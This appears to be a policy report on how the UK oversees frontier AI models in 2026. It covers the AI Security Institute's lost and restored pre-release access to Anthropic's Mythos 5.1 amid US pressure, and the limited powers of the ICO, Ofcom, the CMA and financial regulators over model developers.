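If AISI gets a model only after the US government has finished with it, it may have too little time for testing unless the American review is quick. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts the US preview at up to 30 days before release, and AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks. If American officials used the whole period and the company kept to its launch date, AISI would get the model no earlier than the public.

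On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. It barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the department was concerned people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Wider access returned on 1 July after a cyber security review, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

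On its face, a ban on access by foreign nationals covers British civil servants testing a model as well as foreign customers using it. But the US government allowed AISI to test Mythos 5 in July, even though Anthropic was still limiting that model to selected American organisations, as eWeek pointed out.

The US government also applied pressure without issuing orders. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *white house limits openai model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted a limited release but told staff it was "not our preferred long term model", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

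In July, CNBC's sources said that the US government was deciding which organisations could use the two companies' most restricted models (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). An American official denied this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*). The official may be right about the law, but a company whose two best products the government had just forced off the market would be taking a risk if it treated the next request as optional.

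### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 allows sensitive work that Fable 5.1 blocks. On 9 September, media reports citing the Financial Times said AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had.

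Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. The announcement gave no reason for leaving out AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted on 10 September that the company still had not publicly explained the decision.

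Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that British officials feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026) described a fear in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

Ministers avoided criticising Anthropic in public. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safe. He also mentioned the seat he had given Narayan at the Cabinet table. AJ Bell's account of the exchange, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, records no answer from him about the missing model. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked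 closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

The Astra test supported the government's case, since it showed that American companies as a group had not shut AISI out. Britain was also better placed than the European Union. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and had no access to Mythos 5.1 either.

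Outside government, people disagreed about what the omission meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried that safety would suffer, because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, though neither Anthropic nor the White House gave that as a reason.

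AISI could still have studied Fable 5.1 after its launch, but only as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards in place. Mythos 5.1 also mattered to the UK because it shared a model with Fable 5.1, whose British users depended on those safeguards working.

### The White House request

Anthropic's silence made more sense after Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

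The senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. There is some sense in this, because a model that finds unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government may want to fix its own systems before more people can look for the flaws. But this is a better reason to delay AISI's access briefly than to leave AISI out until after release, especially when private American organisations already have the model.

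The official also told Politico that the US wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Astra seems to contradict this, unless American officials had already finished reviewing that model. The US was asking for priority over AISI, so AISI could still test a model before launch if the American review ended in time.

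Neither company would comment when asked, Anthropic by Politico and OpenAI by Bloomberg, and the White House answered neither of them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

No published account dates the request, so it is not certain that the request caused the omission of Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed". The White House policy fits the facts better than the other possible explanation, the July incident. Anthropic had paused some external cyber tests and AISI had paused its riskiest ones, but AISI still tested Astra during this period by simulating the internet, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

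### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Summarising that report, Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had named only the first two, so it is unclear whether the White House ever asked Google DeepMind to withhold models. Butcher also wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request, which a company can lawfully refuse.

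*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. The British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep that access, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

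Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). According to The Straits Times, American developers could now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration. The change did not oblige any company to share.

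The two governments still disagreed about regulation. At the United Nations in September, Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The reversal suggests that AISI's access can survive such a disagreement, at least when a minister makes access a priority.

### Which models did AISI miss?

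Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI clearly missed. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these three models too, and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly's article appeared.

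| Model | Release | AISI access before release | Later AISI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Yes, 23 October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Yes, 28 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not; unconfirmed | Yes, 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not; unconfirmed | Not in the 23 October results |

AISI eventually tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Both did well in the simulated cyber challenges that it published with its investigation of the July incident, and the missed tests caused no known harm. But those challenges measured whether the models would misbehave, not how much they could help a criminal. The results for Mythos 5.1 also came 52 days after Anthropic gave the model to its partners.

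Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the loss of access matches the time between the two press reports, published on 24 September and 11 October. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. The longer figure better reflects what AISI lost, because developers launched at least four major models in that time and AISI could have tested each one before the public or the developer's partners began using it.

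### Earlier gaps in access

This was not the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch, although The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, wrote that it was. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025. Jones made the narrower claim that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI, but that is also hard to check because the government will not say which models AISI receives.

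Doubts about AISI's access to models arose soon after it was founded. In the spring of 2024, Politico and then a Commons committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. By the end of the year, access had improved enough for AISI and its American counterpart to publish their joint tests.

In 2024, no government had told the companies to withhold their models. The companies had made loosely worded promises and were slow to act on them. Britain could try to fix that by dealing with them directly, and it later negotiated agreements with several. In 2026, Anthropic had a working relationship with AISI and had given it Mythos Preview in April. Better relations with Anthropic could not solve the problem if the US government was the obstacle.

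Journalists revealed the missing access in 2024 and twice in September 2026, and Google confirmed the late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro after parliamentarians and reporters pressed it. Neither AISI nor a minister was the first to tell the public about any of these gaps.

### Whose goodwill does AISI depend on?

AISI needs the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies'. If Politico was right, Anthropic received requests from two governments in September, neither of them legally binding, and followed the one from the US, where it is based. The US government had recently used export controls against the company. The "home government" clause in the Seoul commitments also favours the government of the country where a company is based. The British and American institutes' agreement to share access to models did not prevent the dispute.

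The government can reasonably say that cooperation worked. AISI had access again within weeks, without a new law or a public quarrel, and it had tested Astra in the meantime. AISI also has something to offer in return, because American officials and companies can use its findings and its budget is much larger than CAISI's. McBride thinks it would be "unserious" to base a British strategy on AISI for more than another two years. The reversal counts against his prediction, but one success in October 2026 cannot disprove it, because it runs until 2028.

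Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring this could have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House, which would not itself have been bound by the law. If the June export ban had still been in force, Anthropic might not have been able to sell its models in Britain and obey both countries.

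American control also affects people who never test a model. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned in August that the US government had shown it could withdraw models from service, and that this threatened Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure. An operator that relied on an American model to find weaknesses in its network could lose access to the model during an attack, though it could keep a second supplier ready. AISI faces a narrower problem that is harder to work around, because it can learn about an unreleased model only from its developer.

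Outsiders also cannot yet confirm that the restored access is working, because AISI had published no new pre-release test of a named model by late November, more than six weeks after the reversal.

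## What can the data protection, online safety and competition regulators require?

Three British regulators can legally require frontier AI developers to provide information and can fine them if they refuse, whereas AISI has to ask developers for access to their models. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. Parliament did not design these laws for frontier models, so each regulator can act only where a developer's models involve personal data, a regulated online service or a market.

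### The Information Commissioner and personal data

The ICO enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Both concern personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must have a lawful reason, tell people what it is doing, and respect their rights, such as the right to have data corrected or deleted.

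A language model can involve personal data at every stage. Developers train it on web text that includes names, biographies and forum posts. Users type in private details about themselves and other people. The model may then produce statements about real people, some of them false. In February 2026, William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that the ICO's remit runs from training a model to the apps people download (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026).

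In 2024 the ICO ran a five-part consultation on how data protection law applies to generative AI. It concluded that December that a developer who trains a model on text scraped from the web can realistically rely on only one lawful reason, "legitimate interests". The developer has to identify a specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people whose data it is using. Scraping makes the last step difficult, because people who don't know that a company has their data cannot object. The ICO told developers to be more open about what they collect. It did not ban scraping, and developers carry out the assessment themselves, though the ICO can demand to see it.

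Some of the rules are hard to apply to language models, as Malcolm acknowledged. Unlike a database, a trained model has no record of a person that a company can delete, so the company may have to rely on filters that stop the model from revealing the information. The law also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, but a model trained on less data may be more biased.

The ICO can order a company to hand over information, inspect how it handles data, and order it to change or stop what it is doing. It can also fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds powers to compel witnesses and to require technical reports, which a third party writes and the company pays for. Malcolm said these reports would let the ICO "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models.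 The reports may be the closest any of the three regulators comes to compulsory testing by an outsider, but the ICO can require them only to check compliance with data protection law.

A company must assess the risks before it begins any high-risk use of personal data, and must consult the ICO if it can't reduce them enough. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO has "no veto as such" over a new product. It can still order a company to stop unlawful processing, which might force a product off the market, but it would need evidence of a breach.

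### Three dealings with developers

The ICO has influenced the training of a model before it began. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Britain after the ICO raised concerns. Meta announced in September that it would go ahead, having made it easier for users to object. The ICO said that it had not approved the plan and that Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied. The intervention delayed Meta's use of the data by about three months.

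Snap launched My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that used OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers in February 2023 and for everyone in April. In October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users before launch, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI until it had done a proper assessment.

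The threat of an order led Snap to revise its assessment and show the ICO what it had done to reduce the risks. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without an order or a fine, and warned other companies to assess the risks of generative AI before releasing a product. By then the chatbot had been available to the public for more than a year. The ICO directed its case at Snap, which ran the service, and not at OpenAI, which had built the underlying model.

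The ICO is now investigating a developer directly. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The ICO contacted xAI and the company that runs the social network X on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into both. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images that use people's personal data. The ICO does not appear to have announced a result.

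*X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes data protection law as "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" against Grok, compared with Ofcom's investigation. An image of a real person is personal data whether the chatbot produces it on a social network or in a private conversation. Under the Online Safety Act, whether Ofcom has any power can depend on where the chatbot produces the image.

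### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The first two must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to protect users from it. Those that children are likely to use must also protect children from some legal material, such as content that encourages self-harm. Pornography services must check users' ages.

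A chatbot can fall into any of these categories, depending on how it works. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot covered by the Act can still produce content that the Act doesn't cover. An answer that draws on a live web search may count as search content, while the next answer in the same conversation may not if it comes only from the model. Both answers could be equally dangerous to the user. The limits Parliament set affect many people, since about eight in ten British children and two-thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

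Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that nobody had yet tested these court powers. He expected Ofcom to need them mainly against small foreign services, because large technology companies have staff, investments and customers in Britain that they want to keep.

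Ofcom has built considerable expertise for this work. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that online safety had added 450 people to Ofcom, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Breeze said Ofcom employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. But the Act covers an estimated 150,000 services, from the largest social networks to small forums.

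### The investigation into Grok and X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the images and opened a formal investigation a week later. It wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk that people would use Grok to create and share illegal images, removed such images quickly, and protected children. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. X said it had introduced measures to deal with the problem.

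The investigation covered X because its users could share Grok's images with each other. xAI also offered Grok as a separate service, and Ofcom announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service. Ofcom continued to question xAI and considered a narrower case about whether the company was checking users' ages before showing them pornography. Ofcom's rules on illegal content therefore applied to the model in one product but not in the other, although it had the same weakness in both.

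Later that month, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, for which its researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices. Like AISI, Ofcom was a public body examining how a model behaves, but it was examining a product that was already public, and only after reports that people were being harmed.

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), describes the state of the investigation as of 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after opening the investigation, it had not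 yet reached a provisional decision on the images that prompted it, but it planned another update before the end of the year.

Part of the delay comes from the procedure Parliament set. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and let the company respond before making a final decision. These steps make the decision more likely to survive a legal challenge, but they also mean formal enforcement can take longer than a developer needs to release a new model. So much of Ofcom's practical influence comes from changes a company makes while the case is open.

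### Extending the Act to more chatbots

In December 2025, before the Grok scandal, ministers said they would look at how to regulate chatbots. On 25 February, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Kanishka Narayan still described the gap as a "theoretical possibility" (*Human rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that the Act already covered much of the risk from chatbots. But three weeks earlier, Ofcom had announced that the gap was preventing it from investigating standalone Grok over illegal images.

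*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), about amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. To close this gap, the government proposed a power for ministers to bring unregulated AI services into the Act through regulations, which need much less time in Parliament than a new Act. The bill became law on 29 April, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It also created a criminal offence of developing or supplying AI chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, as Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains.

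This speed leaves Parliament with less control over the rules. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, as saying that the change was "basically [introducing] a third of the Online Safety Act". She objected that ministers could add rules nobody had foreseen. Parliament usually has to accept or reject regulations as a whole, so MPs who support most of the chatbot rules in a set may be unable to remove one they dislike.

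The power has no effect on chatbots until ministers use it. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals would let Ofcom enforce rules on illegal content across conversational AI, image and video generators, and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation began almost 11 months after Ofcom opened its case against X, and regulations can follow only after it closes in late January 2027.

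New rules on illegal content would close the legal gap that protected standalone Grok. They would not by themselves give Ofcom the power to examine an unreleased model or decide whether a model is too good at hacking to be released to the public.

### The Competition and Markets Authority

The CMA's interest in language models is mainly economic. It looks for companies that use their control of computer chips, data or popular products to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Under the Competition Act 1998, it can punish agreements that restrict competition and abuses of a dominant position. It reviews mergers under the Enterprise Act 2002, and can block one or make a company sell part of its business. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology companies and decide, without going to court, whether a company has broken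 consumer law.

The CMA can demand information under all these laws. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, consumer law or one of the CMA's rules of conduct. In principle, consumer law could apply to a developer that misled the public about how safe its chatbot was.

The CMA began reviewing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, in May 2023. Its first report, that September, proposed principles such as giving smaller companies continued access to data and computing power, and letting customers switch between models. By April 2024 it was more worried, having found a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. It feared that these companies could restrict access to what rivals need to build models, use their existing products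 to steer customers towards their own AI, and use partnerships to strengthen their position.

The reviews gave developers no new duties, because the principles are not binding. To intervene in a partnership, the CMA had to show that it counted as a merger. A partnership counts only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy and the deal is big enough in the UK. At the time of these cases, the size test generally required the company being acquired to have a UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together to supply at least a quarter of some product or service.

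All three of the main partnerships fell outside these rules, each for a different reason. In September 2024 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the companies' combined share of supply was too small, so it did not need to decide whether Amazon had gained influence. In November it found that Google's investment in Anthropic had not given Google material influence over it.

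The CMA took almost 15 months to decide whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It began looking at the partnership in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since acquired control of it. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Because the level of control had not changed, there was no new merger to review. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

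These decisions closed the three cases without an in-depth investigation, though a later deal that gave an investor more control could lead to a new case. The CMA has had more success with the 2024 Act. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's search business. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which use language models to answer searches, so the CMA can regulate how Google treats publishers whose work appears in those answers. The designation does not cover the Gemini assistant for now.

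The CMA has no power to judge whether a model is safe. Competition law could complicate cooperation on safety, because two developers who agreed to delay a product might be restricting competition. The law allows some agreements that benefit consumers, so a genuine safety agreement could be legal, but the developers would need legal advice before making one.

### How the three coordinate

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom created the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined later. The DRCF has no legal powers, so it cannot give orders to developers or settle disputes between its members. The regulators use it to share expertise, plan joint work and help companies whose products fall under several sets of rules. Recent projects include a call for evidence on AI agents and a hub for companies developing new products.

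When regulators cooperate on particular cases, they mostly do so directly, in pairs. The ICO and Ofcom share an office, and have worked together on age checks and on Grok. Cooperation mattered in the Grok case because Ofcom could investigate what X did about the images, but only the ICO could examine how xAI had developed the model.

Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the DRCF also has a strong relationship with AISI. Breeze said AISI's research on harms to society was particularly useful to Ofcom because "we do not have powers into that upstream layer", meaning the development of the models. Unlike AISI, Ofcom can penalise a company, but it may have nothing to investigate until the public is using the model. AISI may also be limited in what it can pass on, because it keeps information about unreleased models secret.

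Breeze said four members is "about right" because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would deal with a model that discriminated against job applicants, is not a member. The commission's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the same hearing that its annual budget had been frozen at £17.1 million for years and that it lacked money more than powers.

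The regulators did not ask to be replaced by a single AI regulator. Breeze said that if a coordinating body existed, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise, while Stephenson's priority was proper funding for the existing regulators. Computer Weekly's report that the regulators favoured a coordinating body slightly overstates their support for one.

### Where these laws stop

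The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned the regulators during an inquiry that began in July 2025. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), concludes that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI and describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates AI regulation, so people can be harmed and have nowhere to seek a remedy.

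The Joint Committee on Human Rights explained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that UK laws apply to AI mainly when somebody deploys it. Regulators have no power to test systems before release, or to stop a release because the risk is unacceptable. Data protection law is a partial exception, as the ICO showed with Meta's training plans. But it protects personal data, and a model could help someone design a pathogen or attack a power station without using any. Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models".

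The committee's other main complaint is that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their models. For example, a small employer might use an American company's model to sort job applications. If the model favours men, the employer may have broken equality law. It probably did not know how the developer had trained the model, could not retrain it, and had to accept the developer's standard terms. The developer was much better placed to find the problem, but has less reason to look for it if somebody else will pay.

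The government told the inquiry that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". This makes it clear whom victims can hold responsible, and it is often fair, because a deployer chooses what to use a model for. But it does little to make the developer fix a fault in a model that thousands of deployers use. Parliament can put responsibility on developers, as it did with the new chatbot offence in the Crime and Policing Act.

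The committee wants a law that gives every company in the supply chain duties matching its role and the seriousness of the risk, and a new regulator to enforce it. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. Its 20 recommendations include a ban on very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, for instance by evading human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

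### The government's case for sector regulators

Narayan defended the government's reliance on existing regulators to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, seven months before its report. He said that a company's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method, and that the government can regulate better when it starts from a specific harm. He acknowledged that most regulators check compliance after release, but said that AISI assesses models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

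There are good reasons to have existing regulators oversee AI. Ofcom has spent years learning how online services work, and the ICO how companies use data. A new AI regulator would have to learn this itself or keep asking them. Chatbots, medical software and facial recognition also raise such different problems that one set of detailed rules would suit few of them.

The approach depends on somebody noticing what no regulator covers. Dame Chi Onwurah, who joined the committee for the session, asked Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole. The government had found one gap, in online safety, and acted on it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for others, but offered to ask them.

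Narayan also relied on AISI to find dangers before release, but none of these three regulators could stop a release on the basis of AISI's findings.

| Regulator | Main powers | Reach to the developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Demand information and technical reports; order a company to change or stop its use of data; fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Direct, from training onwards, where the model involves personal data | No veto over a release; no power over dangerous abilities that involve no personal data |
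| Ofcom | Demand information; fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue; ask a court to block a service | Only if the developer provides a regulated service | Some standalone chatbots remain outside the Act until ministers make regulations; no power to test unreleased models |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Demand information; block or undo mergers; set rules for the most powerful technology companies; fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Direct, over mergers, conduct in the market and treatment of consumers | No power to judge a model's safety; some partnerships do not count as mergers |

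## How do financial and infrastructure regulators deal with frontier models?

Financial and infrastructure regulators oversee frontier models indirectly, through the organisations that use them. The Bank of England can require a bank to control the risks of any system it builds on an OpenAI model, but it can't order OpenAI to test the model. A bank that can't control those risks has to change the system or give it up, and the developer may lose a customer.

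A bank may also need protection from a model it never bought. If a criminal uses an AI agent to break into the bank's network, rules about choosing suppliers carefully don't help. The regulator can only make sure that the bank is hard to attack and quick to recover.

### Banks and the models they buy

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Bank itself looks for dangers to the whole financial system. None of them has a separate rulebook for AI. A lender must treat applicants fairly whether a person or a model rejects their application, and named senior managers answer for failures in their part of the business. The PRA also expects larger banks to keep a list of the models they rely on and to have them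 checked independently.

That last expectation suits a statistical model the bank built itself. With a frontier model, the bank can test the answers but usually can't inspect the training data, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found that 53% of firms' "high-materiality" AI systems, broadly the ones that matter most to the business, involved AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure covers many suppliers besides the frontier developers.

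The FCA runs two voluntary schemes for firms that want to try AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data for early experiments. In AI Live Testing, FCA staff work with firms that are ready to use a system with real customers. Both schemes examine what the firm has built, so a mortgage chatbot could do well in either even if its underlying model would help somebody attack a power station.

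The Bank of England's CBEST scheme tests financial firms' defences by having specialists attack their live systems using the methods of real criminals and hostile states. These tests could show how well a bank would withstand attackers who use AI.

### The critical third parties regime

A single bank has little influence over a supplier the size of Microsoft. Parliament therefore gave the financial regulators powers in 2023 over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. A supplier comes under the regime in four steps:

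1. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA usually recommend the supplier to the Treasury, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains.
2. The Treasury gathers evidence and consults the supplier and the regulators. It asks whether disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.
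3. If so, the Treasury can designate the supplier in regulations, under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.
4. The regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, apply to the supplier immediately.

The supplier must then manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. It must also test its resilience and assess itself regularly, as Tech Monitor reported. The regulators can demand information and enforce their rules, but only for the services that the financial system depends on. They are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this work, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

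The Treasury designated the first four suppliers from 13 July 2026, the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies that provide cloud services (computing power and storage over the internet). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google and Microsoft develop frontier models, but the Treasury designated them for their cloud services. The rules may therefore help keep a model available to a bank that reaches it through one of these clouds, but they don't establish whether the model's answers are reliable.

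The test does not exclude developers, and the November designations went well beyond cloud computing. If enough banks built important services on one model, its sudden loss could threaten the financial system. Models can become unavailable suddenly, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June, when Anthropic withdrew them after the US export ban. Under this regime, Anthropic would have had to plan for such a disruption and keep British regulators informed, but the regulators could not have overturned the ban.

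### What the Treasury Committee wanted

The Commons Treasury Committee began examining AI in finance in February 2025. It asked both the authorities and AI providers for evidence, and published the providers' responses on 9 October (Treasury Committee, 2025). In its January 2026 report, the committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for waiting to see how the risks developed. It wanted stress tests based on an AI failure, clearer FCA guidance on how existing rules apply, and the designation of critical AI and cloud providers.

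The Treasury has since acted on the cloud part of that last recommendation. The City minister, Rachel Blake, told the committee in July that the first designations were "an important first step", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). She expected more designations, but only for "a small number" of suppliers.

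Regulators have some reason to start with the cloud companies. They have years of experience with outages, and a bank can often switch to another model more easily than it can move all its systems to another cloud. But a model can also fail while it is still running. If many lenders used the same model and it misjudged the same kind of borrower, they could all make the same mistake before anybody noticed, and a backup supplier would not help. The committee's proposed stress tests could explore this kind of failure.

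### Mythos and attacks from outside

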